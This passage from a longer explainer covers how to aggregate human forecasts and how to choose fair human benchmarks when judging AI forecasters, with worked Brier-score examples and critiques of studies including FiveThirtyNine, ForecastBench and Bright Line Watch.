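| Panelist 3 | 102 | 103 | 1.0% |
| Panelist 4 | 104 | 105 | 1.0% |
| Panelist 5 | 106 | 107 | 0.9% |
| Median | 102 | 105 | 1.0% |

Growth between the two median levels is 2.9%, almost three times what four of the five panelists expect. The bank calculates the 25th and 75th percentiles of growth from each panelist's growth rate, so in this example both are close to 1%. The official figure of 2.9% would lie outside the range that is supposed to contain the middle half of the panel. The bank therefore warns users in the documentation not to plot the official growth figure with these percentiles.

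The difference is usually small. Doelp and Mboup (2021), in *Battle of the Forecasts*, compared the two methods on nine series from 1968 to 2018 and found few significant differences in accuracy. One of the larger differences was for federal government spending two quarters into the forecast, where the typical error was 9.2 percentage points with the bank's method and 9.6 with the median of the growth rates. The bank chose its method to guard against typing errors and outliers, though in the table above that method gives one unusual panelist more influence.

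When growth is being scored, the median of the growth rates has a clear advantage as a benchmark because it is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as half of the panel. That guarantee holds only for the median of the quantity being scored, so it doesn't cover the official 2.9%. If growth in the example turns out to be 1%, four of the five panelists will have been more accurate than the official figure.

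### Report the number, the spread and an interval

A published median should come with the number of people who answered that question, a measure of their disagreement, and an interval showing how much the median might vary across panels drawn from the same pool. The Philadelphia Fed measures disagreement with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Suppose eight people estimate an event's probability at 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 18%, 25%, 30% and 60%. The median is 15%, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from about 9.5% to 26%.

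The interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the eight people are a random sample from a large pool, whether each one's forecast falls below the pool's median is like a coin toss. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest forecast misses that median only if at most one of the eight forecasts is below it or at most one is above it. Of the 256 sequences of eight tosses, 1 has no heads and 8 have exactly one, and the same holds for tails. The chance of missing is 18/256, or 7%, so the range from 8% to 30% is a 93% interval.

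| Range | Interval | Chance of containing the pool's median |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 5% to 60% | 99.2% |
| Second-lowest to second-highest | 8% to 30% | 93.0% |
| Third-lowest to third-highest | 10% to 25% | 71.1% |

No pair of forecasts gives exactly 95% coverage, so the report should state the actual figure. Even the full range of a panel of five gives only 93.75%, but a panel of six can reach 95%.

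The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for weighted medians and other aggregates. A computer draws eight forecasts at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and takes their median. It does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For this panel the range is again 8% to 30%. The bootstrap adds little for small panels because it can only reuse the few original forecasts, and the "95%" label overstates the range's reliability here.

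A common error is to present the interquartile range as the uncertainty in the median. If ten people had given each of the eight answers, the interquartile range would still run from 9.5% to 26%, but a 95% interval for the median would narrow to 12% to 18%. An interval that stays equally wide as the panel grows is a sign of this error.

Even a correct interval covers only the uncertainty from which forecasters happened to be on the panel, not errors the whole pool shares. Overlapping intervals don't show that an AI and a panel are equally accurate, which requires a test on their scores. The report should also state how the organiser weighted the forecasts and when people gave them. For the panel of eight, it could read: "Median 15% (eight forecasters, equal weights, all answers from one week; middle half 9.5% to 26%; 93% interval 8% to 30%)." If the organiser can also publish the individual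 forecasts, as the Philadelphia Fed does under confidential ID numbers, readers can calculate any other aggregate.

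## Choosing the human benchmark for an AI forecast

Researchers can score an AI against a panel's median forecast or against several other human benchmarks from the same panel, so "the AI forecasts better than people" means little until the reader knows which benchmark the researchers used.

### Seven benchmarks and what they test

In an earlier example, three events all happened, and each of three people gave a 90% chance to two of them and 10% to the other. An AI that gave all three events a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.09 on each.

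| Benchmark | Question it answers | Score in the example | Does the AI (0.09) beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | Does the AI score better, on average, than a member picked at random? | 0.277 | Yes |
| Median forecaster | Is the AI more accurate than at least half of the members? | 0.277 | Yes |
| Best individual | Is the AI more accurate than every member? | 0.277 | Yes |
| Panel mean | Is the AI better than the average of everyone's forecasts? | 0.134 | Yes |
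| Extremized mean (a = 2.5) | Is the AI better than the panel after a correction for underconfidence? | 0.041 | No |
| Panel median | Is the AI better than the middle forecast on each question? | 0.010 | No |
| Market price | Does the AI know anything that traders don't? | No market | – |

This AI has no skill, because it gives the same answer to every question. It does well only because all three events happened, and it would score 0.49 on an event that didn't happen. A press release could still truthfully say that the AI beat every human forecaster.

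The first three benchmarks coincide here because the three people are equally accurate. In the earlier table, Ana, Ben and Carl scored 0.127, 0.137 and 0.190, an average of 0.151. An AI scoring 0.145 would beat the average individual but lose to Ben, the median forecaster, because Carl's poor score raises the average. In a paid online survey with many careless answers, the average individual can be very easy to beat.

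The best individual score in a panel is partly luck. If 100 equally skilled people have average scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them will score about 0.05 better than the typical one. A researcher who wants to test an AI against a top forecaster should choose that person by their scores on earlier questions.

A market price is also an aggregate, in which traders who stake more money have more influence. It is the natural benchmark for someone who wants to bet, or who can already look up the price for free. However, an AI with internet access can look it up too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market. For one of those decisions, the system's written rationale listed market-based trackers as a main source. When an AI relies on such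 sources, matching the market shows little about its judgment.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a similar limit on ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI and human forecasters that gives market prices with some of its questions. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 beat the market prices they were given.

Thinly traded markets have the opposite problem of being too easy to beat. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) criticises a paper that claimed human-level results against prices on Manifold, a prediction site. That paper used questions that resolved within two weeks, many of which probably had few traders. It also compared prices from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts from an unspecified later date, when more information was available. A price is a fair benchmark only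 if it comes from the same moment as the AI's forecast.

### How many people an AI is worth

Even when two studies both use the panel mean, an AI faces a harder test against 500 people than against five. Suppose a researcher draws n forecasters at random from a large pool. On one question, the pool's forecasts have a mean μ and a variance σ², and the outcome is y. The mean of the n forecasts, m, varies from draw to draw around μ with a variance of σ²/n, so

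expected (m − y)² = (μ − y)² + σ²/n.

The first term is the score of the whole pool's mean, which adding people cannot improve. The second is the penalty for having only n people. Averaged over many questions, this becomes

expected Brier score of the panel mean = S + V/n,

where S is the score of a very large crowd and V is the average variance of the forecasts. With S = 0.10 and V = 0.04, the scores are:

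| People in the panel | Expected Brier score of the panel mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.104 |
| 40 | 0.101 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 |

An AI that scores 0.11 on the same questions is as accurate as the mean forecast of four people. In general, an AI with score A has an equivalent panel size of V/(A − S), here 0.04/0.01 = 4. If A is 0.10 or lower, the AI is at least as good as the mean forecast of any number of people from this pool. If A is above 0.14, it is worse than one person picked at random.

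A panel's published average individual score and the published score of its mean forecast are enough to estimate S and V. Suppose a panel of 10 has an average individual score of 0.140 and its mean forecast scores 0.104. By the variance identity, the gap of 0.036 is the variance of the forecasts within the panel. A sample's variance around its own mean slightly underestimates the pool's variance, so the estimate of V is 0.036 × 10/9 = 0.04. The estimate of S, the large-crowd score, is then 0.104 − 0.04/10 = 0.10.

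The equivalent panel size is easy to understand but very sensitive to error in the AI's score. If the AI's true score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.12, its equivalent panel could be anywhere from two people to an unlimited crowd. The size also applies only to the pool that the panel came from. An AI that matches a panel of forty members of the public may forecast less accurately than one superforecaster. The formula assumes that people forecast independently, which they don't if they can see each other's answers.

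The panel median has no equally simple formula, but a researcher with the individual forecasts can estimate the curve by drawing many random groups of each size, as Han and Budescu did with their accounting students, and averaging the Brier scores of the groups' medians. The AI's equivalent panel size is the size at which the curve reaches the AI's score. This subsampling cannot show how a panel larger than the real one would have done.

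The equivalent size can differ greatly between the mean and the median. In the earlier panel, each member says 90% about events that all happen, except on a random third of the questions, where the member says 10%. The AI that always says 70% scores 0.09. The panel mean's score never falls below 0.134, so the AI beats the mean of any number of people. The panel median scores 0.126 with 9 people, 0.093 with 13 and 0.081 with 15, so the AI's equivalent size is about 13 people.

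Odd and even panels also need separate curves. In this example the median of 12 people scores 0.090, slightly better than the median of 13. When 12 people split evenly between 90% and 10%, their median is 50%, which scores better on average than the 90% or 10% median that a 13th member would produce.

### One model against a crowd

People disagree about whether it is fair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced new results in October 2025, one reader called its main comparison "a bit unfair". The institute had compared one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any of its members. The reader wanted to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

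In its article, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting and discloses the conflict of interest, defined a human-level AI as one that matches the crowd's forecast on a large random sample of questions from a good platform. A commenter objected that this bar is too high, because the crowd already forecasts better than almost any human. FutureSearch replied that a few enthusiastic people do perform at roughly the crowd's level, and that the papers it criticised had claimed to match or beat the crowd.

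The main argument for using the crowd median as the benchmark is that a buyer wants to compare the AI with what it would replace. A ministry that already pays ten forecasters has their median, and it should switch only if the AI is better, or nearly as good and much cheaper. It doesn't matter to the ministry that the median took ten people to produce.

Most people who might use an AI forecaster have no such panel. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes how hard it is to consult human superforecasters: a client has to find them, agree on the exact wording, wait weeks and pay tens of thousands of dollars. In one example, FutureSearch's AI estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, which took five minutes and cost $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Few people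 would convene a panel about colds, so their realistic alternative to the AI is one person's guess. The right benchmark is therefore the average individual or the median forecaster.

The right human benchmark depends on the claim. A claim that a model forecasts as well as a person calls for a comparison with individuals, while a claim that it could replace a panel calls for a comparison with the best forecast the panel can produce. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that even the superforecaster median on ForecastBench is too weak for the second comparison. The forecasters behind that median worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, while Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

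The objection that a single model is being compared with a panel of people also applies to fewer AI systems than it used to. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes two leading entries on ForecastBench. xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from one model. The entry from the company Cassi combined forecasts from two different models, then used a further model to analyse their reasoning and produce the final number.

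Eight runs of one model are still not equivalent to eight people. The formula S + V/n also holds for repeated runs, with V as the variance between them, but S then includes every error the model makes in all of them. Different models share fewer errors. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 4.51 points per question on the site's head-to-head scale, where zero means equal accuracy. A team of ten bots trailed the same professionals by only 1.25 points. Both figures fairly describe how bots compared with professionals, so a report that gives only one should say whether it is for a single bot or a team.

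### Adjusting one side and not the other

The best-known claim of superhuman forecasting depended on this kind of mismatch. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o that searches for news articles and then writes out reasons and a probability. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, the bot's accuracy was 87.7%, against 87.0% for the crowd. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that roughly matches the crowd is superhuman too.

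The announcement does not define accuracy. If it means the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, the gap is about one question out of 177, and a forecast of 51% earns the same credit as one of 99%. The Brier scores from the same test are more informative:

| The bot's forecasts | Bot | Crowd | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the bot produced them | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | Crowd |
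| After recalibration | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | Bot |

Recalibration corrects a forecaster's habitual over- or underconfidence. The version used here, Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another. If the added constant is zero, this is the same formula as extremizing. The crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated, although crowds are often underconfident.

FutureSearch therefore asked whether the bot would also beat a crowd whose forecasts had received the same treatment. The bot's lead was only 0.0018. On the 847 Metaculus questions discussed earlier, replacing the median with the geometric mean of odds improved the crowd's score by more than that, 0.005, without any extremizing. Those were different questions, so this doesn't prove that an adjusted crowd would have won.

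Other replies in the forum discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* questioned the score itself. Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o knew about Mike Johnson's election as Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, after the model's supposed training cutoff. One of the Metaculus questions was about that election. Another participant wanted someone else to check the replication before trusting it.

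The bot's searches may also have given it information from after its cutoff date, although it was supposed to read only articles published before then. One critic searched for an Israeli attack on Iran, with results limited to before October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The critic later found that the code checked for signs of updating, but doubted that this would catch everything. Articles that predicted an event correctly, for instance, may attract more readers afterwards and so rank higher in search results. The human crowd forecast before the events and had no such help.

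Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) later argued that leaks of this kind make many claims of human-level AI forecasting hard to trust. Metaculus staff had offered a simpler remedy in the forum discussion: Metaculus would pay for the bot to enter a live tournament on questions whose answers nobody could yet know.

A researcher can also treat the two sides unequally by summarising their scores differently. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares 12 models with professional forecasters hired by Metaculus. It sets the average of the Brier scores of OpenAI's o3 over the questions, 0.1352, against the median of the experts' scores, 0.0225, and concludes that the experts were far better. The experts' average, in the same table, is 0.1573, which is worse than o3's.

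A median of Brier scores, which is different from the Brier score of a panel median, is a poor measure of accuracy because it ignores the worst misses. For example, someone who says 90% about ten events, of which eight happen, has a median score of 0.01 but an average score of 0.17. Someone who is certain about everything and right slightly more than half the time has a perfect median score of 0. The experts' median score of 0.0225 means only that on half of the questions their forecasts were within 15 percentage points of the outcome.

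Comparing averages does not show that o3 was better than the experts either, because the experts answered 157 questions and o3 answered 334. On a second, smaller set of questions, the experts averaged 0.1222 and o3 averaged 0.1375, but o3 again answered more questions. A fair comparison would use average scores on only the questions that both answered. Lu also compares o3 with a crowd score of 0.149, which comes from Halawi's earlier paper and a different set of questions. Lu notes that scores on different questions are not directly comparable, but still concludes that models have surpassed the crowd.

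### Twelve models against 925 people

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared the median forecast of a group of language models with the median human forecast, rather than comparing a single model with a crowd. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, asked each model three times, and took the median of all the answers. The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

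The tournament's 925 human forecasters include everyone who forecast at least once, so the panel on any one question was smaller. The study also recorded the human median within about two days of each question opening, possibly before many people had answered. A later human median would probably have been harder to beat, but it would also have reflected newer information than the models had.

The verdict changes with the way one summarises the models:

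| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 12 models' individual scores | 0.23 |
| Median of the models' forecasts | 0.20 |
| Median of the human forecasts | 0.19 |
| GPT-4, the best single model | 0.15 |

The difference between GPT-4 and the human median was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone looks clearly better than the human crowd. GPT-4 was also the best of 12 models, and it was identified as the best only by its scores on these 31 questions. The human crowd was the only one of the four with full access to the news, and nine of the 12 models could not search the internet.

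Finding no significant difference on 31 questions does not show that two forecasters are equally good. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added an unplanned test of whether the scores were within 0.081 of each other. They concluded that the two crowds were equally accurate within those bounds, but warned that the bounds were wide. FutureSearch pointed out that a forecaster scoring 0.271 would count as equivalent to the human crowd, even though always answering 50% gets a better score of 0.25. By the same standard, superforecasters with a score of 0.146 would be equivalent to ordinary forecasters with 0.195.

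The study also points to a use for AI that a contest between AI and humans can miss. A model that loses to a panel may still improve it. By the variance identity, the average of two forecasts scores

(A + H)/2 − D/4,

where A and H are the two forecasters' Brier scores and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the AI scores 0.20, the panel median scores 0.19 and they typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average of the two scores 0.195 − 0.01 = 0.185, which is better than either. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. Both improved, but simply averaging the model's first forecast with the human median did better still.

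Both 2024 results are out of date because they concern models that are several generations old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The superforecaster median is a much stronger benchmark than either crowd from 2024, and the AI systems made their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

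### Four forecasts of the same events

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy, has started to publish several human benchmarks side by side. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July survey of 568 political scientists. The companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), gives the experts' median forecast, a calibrated version of that median, the Metaculus community's forecast, and the forecasts of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

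The calibrated version corrects for the experts' record of overestimating the chance of bad events. Using it adjusts only the human side of the comparison, whereas the FiveThirtyNine test adjusted only the AI side. Publishing the raw median beside the adjusted one solves most of the problem, because readers can see how much the comparison depends on the adjustment. For questions with several outcomes, Bright Line Watch reports the experts' means instead of medians so the probabilities add up to 100%.

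These forecasts cannot yet show who is more accurate. Eleven of the 37 events that Metaculus was tracking for 2025–2026 had occurred by the time of the report, but the experts forecast only six events, and some of those concern 2027 and 2028. Six questions would be too few even if all of them had resolved. Suppose the experts put one event at 5% and an AI put it at 30%. If the event happens, that question alone moves the AI ahead by 0.069 in average Brier score across the six questions, but if it doesn't, the experts gain only 0.015. The AI systems and the adjusted experts already disagree about whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator will refuse to concede after the 2026 election, which the AI systems thought more likely.

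The forecasts also come from different dates. Mantic produced its forecasts on 16 June, and the experts answered in July. The Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so they could reflect eight more weeks of news than Mantic's. Anyone who scores these forecasts later should replace the August figures with the Metaculus community's forecasts from the day each AI made its forecast.

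## AI systems against the superforecaster median on ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives AI systems hundreds of new yes-or-no questions every two weeks about outcomes that nobody knows yet. Every system answers by the same deadline, which removes the mismatch of dates in Bright Line Watch's comparison. The human data consist of only two panel medians from a single round in July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has compared every later AI system with them.

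### The two human panels

The medians in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) come from people's forecasts on 200 questions of two kinds. Market questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a politician would blame an election defeat on a deepfake. Dataset questions came from templates filled in with public data series, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on a later date than on the day the forecasts were due. People answered each dataset question for several future dates.

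The researchers recruited the 500 members of the public panel through Facebook adverts and Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each member answered 20 random questions in about an hour for $10. Every question got at least 40 answers, and the average was 49.

The other panel had 39 superforecasters, who received at least $1,000 each and had nine days. They too started with 20 random questions each. About halfway through, the researchers moved them into a group stage, where they could read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, revise their own answers and take on more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and an average of eight. The random assignments account for only about four of the eight (39 × 20 = 780 forecasts for 200 questions), so roughly half the forecasts were on questions the superforecasters chose themselves, probably ones they felt they knew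 something about.

The previous section's formula for how many people an AI is equivalent to assumes independent forecasts, so it can't be used here, where the median comes from eight people who have read each other's reasons. Discussion can correct a misreading of a question, but it can also spread one person's mistake.

### The 2024 scores

Karger and colleagues scored 17 language models and the median forecast of each panel on the same questions. The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score, so the 76 market forecasts counted as much as the 422 dataset forecasts.

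| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Market price (50% on dataset questions) | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

The superforecaster median clearly outperformed the AI systems on ForecastBench. The best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. It tied with the public overall only because its better results on dataset questions offset its worse results on market questions.

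Even so, the best model probably did better against individual people than the tie suggests, because a panel median is usually much more accurate than one member. If the gap between the median and a typical member was about 0.05, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found for the mean forecast of untrained people, the typical member of the public scored about 0.17, and the best model was probably ahead of most people in the survey.

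Individual scores would replace that guess, but the paper's leaderboards list only the two medians. Karger and colleagues released the medians first and said they would release individual forecasts after anonymising the written explanations. Anyone scoring those forecasts will have to adjust for question difficulty, because each person answered a different random set of questions. The superforecasters' individual answers will also reflect what they learned in the group stage.

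The last row of the table is for an imaginary forecaster that submits the market price on the day forecasts are due. It did as well as the superforecasters on market questions, but the scoring helped it. Some of those questions were still open, and the researchers scored these against the crowd's latest forecast instead of the outcome. If the crowd's forecast stays at 40%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a copy of the crowd's forecast scores a perfect 0, even if the event never happens. According to Dominus, the superforecasters were ahead once 57 of the questions had resolved, with 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003.

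### Medians of models

Karger and colleagues also built panels of models. They put three prompts written by superforecasters to three models, which gave nine forecasts per question. To choose models and aggregates, they had first run a test on older questions that had already resolved:

| Forecast | Brier score on older questions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 0.178 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.207 |
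| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 0.214 |
| Median of the models | 0.197 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.197 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.194 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.194 |

The choice of aggregate made a difference of 0.003, far less than the margin of error of 0.024. All four aggregates were worse than Claude alone, and the median was barely better than the average of the three models' scores. Claude's lead may come partly from outcomes in its training data, because the questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 and the newest models' training data ran past that point.

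On ForecastBench's full set of 1,000 questions, the three panels of models scored 0.155, 0.157 and 0.157, while Claude scored 0.123 with market prices and 0.144 without them. The leaderboard doesn't show which panel used the median, but the panels' scores are so close that it hardly matters.

The panels scored about 0.243 on dataset questions, almost the same as always forecasting 50%. On market questions they scored about 0.07, much better than the components that appear on the same leaderboard, which scored between 0.124 and 0.131. Missing answers are a likely explanation. ForecastBench fills in a missing dataset forecast with 50% and a missing market forecast with the crowd's own forecast, which would produce this pattern. If so, these scores are weak evidence of how well a panel of models forecasts.

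### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

AI systems released since 2024 have answered other questions than the superforecasters did, and one set may simply have been easier. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. For dataset questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats every score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, and estimates all the numbers together. The method depends on forecasters who answered both sets. Here is a simplified example:

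| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| New system | – | 0.14 |

The new system's raw score is worse than the superforecasters'. But the older model did 0.05 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 ones, so the method counts the 2026 questions as 0.05 harder. Subtracting that from the new system's score gives 0.09, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.10.

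The conclusion depends on the assumption that each set was equally hard for every forecaster. If 0.03 of the older model's decline came from its knowledge going out of date, then the 2026 questions were only 0.02 harder, the new system's adjusted score is 0.12, and the superforecasters are ahead. The institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, the date on which their training data end. As a result, no model from the 2024 round can serve as a direct link to 2026, so the comparison has to run through a chain of models, and each link adds some error.

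For market questions, the institute adjusts a forecaster's Brier score without a chain, by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, where a negative score means they beat the market.

This adjustment wrongly assumes that beating the market is equally hard on every question. Dominus found that when the market's score on a question was worse by 0.10, the average forecaster's was worse by only about 0.067. Forecasters who happen to get more of the questions on which markets score poorly therefore look better than they should. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this error doesn't explain their lead over the market.

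### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed fixed

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of Brier scores. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always forecasting 50% gives 50% and perfect foresight gives 100%. The superforecasters' overall Brier score at the time, 0.086, is about 71% on this scale. That does not mean they got 71% of the questions right. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time and has an index of 51%.

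An adjusted market score can be negative, and a negative number has no square root. The institute therefore adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool before it converts the score. Dominus showed what this did to the superforecasters' published market score in 2026:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score (lower is better) | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.056 | 0.077 |
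| Sum | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Published Brier Index (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters made no new forecasts in those four months and their adjusted score stayed the same, but their index fell by 4.7 points because the average market question in the pool had become harder. An AI system's index from August is therefore not comparable with the superforecasters' index from April, even though both come from the same leaderboard column.

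### From a clear gap to likely parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the superforecaster median was still ahead of every model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had not forecast any of the same questions. The public median had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

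They also projected from the trend in the models' scores that the models would reach the superforecaster median in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026 the projected date had moved to March 2027. That projection also fitted a straight line to the Brier score, and fitting one to the Brier Index instead moved the date to May 2027, although the forecasts and rankings were identical.

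The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity in July 2026 using an easier standard than the one in the projections. The projections used a trend line to estimate when the best models would match the superforecasters' score, while the July announcement required only that the difference be too small to be statistically significant.

Cassi's system was at the top. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and reported a one-sided p-value, roughly the chance of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but, as with Schoenegger and colleagues' 31 questions, that doesn't show equal accuracy. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also interprets "parity" in this limited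 sense. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people but now thinks they are close.

Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and base rates, which language models do well. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but that leaderboard covers only dataset questions and includes systems after about ten days. Its early results can reverse. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

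The institute cautions that the superforecasters last forecast in 2024, so the comparison rests on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap a lot and that results may shift as more questions resolve.

Testing a new system on questions that superforecasters have already answered would avoid the extrapolation. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a system that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Because those rounds had already resolved, the system could have picked up hints of the answers. The review doesn't accept such results as conclusive and calls for tests on live questions.

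### Market prices as an input

For each market question, ForecastBench's tournament entries receive the market price from ten days before the deadline. A model can copy this price and do well without forecasting anything. According to Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. It led the other models on market questions, even though several were newer.

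Models forecast much better when given the price. The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus calculated that their typical Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse.

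None of the 527 entries that Dominus tested beat the market after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 were significantly worse. Only two, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017), beat the market in an uncorrected test, about as many as expected by chance.

Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, before any of the outcomes. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute named Cassi's system in July for leading on market questions, and the August test relied on largely the same questions.

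The test was also harder than "the price they were shown" suggests, because it used the adjusted score, which compares each forecast with the market price on the day of the deadline. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw. Outside teams can also look up the latest price, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't show which price a system used, or whether it used one at all.

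The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their median on market questions is best understood as a market price that a few experts have corrected, and the 0.0173 by which they beat the market measures how much those corrections helped. Models that don't see the price have a harder task than the superforecasters did. If a model does see it and matches the superforecasters' score, it has improved on the market about as much as they did.

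### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, has published two replies to claims based on ForecastBench. The first, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, came out in April 2026, when the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. The second followed the July announcement.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. This comparison weakens over time because it relies on a longer chain of intermediate comparisons every year. The forecasts themselves don't get worse with age, since the superforecasters were using the information available in July 2024 to predict later events. Good Judgment also points out that the dataset templates have since become public, so developers can build systems to suit them, while the superforecasters had not seen them before.

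Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked largely alone is only partly right. They could discuss every question in the group stage, although a few days of comments is less than the sustained teamwork Good Judgment organises. It also says that even its smallest projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average here. By the formula in the previous section, if the variance of their forecasts were 0.04, going from 8 people to 16 would improve the panel mean by only 0.0025. Adding similar forecasters would therefore help much less than better teamwork might.

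Good Judgment is right that the superforecasters had little chance to update. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, whereas a superforecaster who answered early and never returned to the question could have missed more than a week of news. Neither side can revise its forecast after the deadline, so the benchmark doesn't measure which side responds better to new events, a skill many clients would pay for.

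The objection to the questions themselves is harder to settle. Good Judgment notes that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about a data series. Its clients ask about new situations with little data, and often want a probability for each of several outcomes. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so those clients can't learn much from a tie there. Alexander (2026) gives another example of this limit in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reporting that experts at the institute still considered AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one event is if another happens.

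Good Judgment's own evidence is thin as well. It says its client work has not shown language models equalling superforecasters, but admits that the sample is small. It also says its forecasters beat the market on Federal Reserve decisions, for instance by staying at 100% before a cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, their Brier score was 0.0064 better than the market's. If the Fed had not cut, it would have been 0.15 worse. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the score on average only if the true chance is above 96%, and one correct forecast isn't enough to show that the chance was that high.

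### The new superforecaster round

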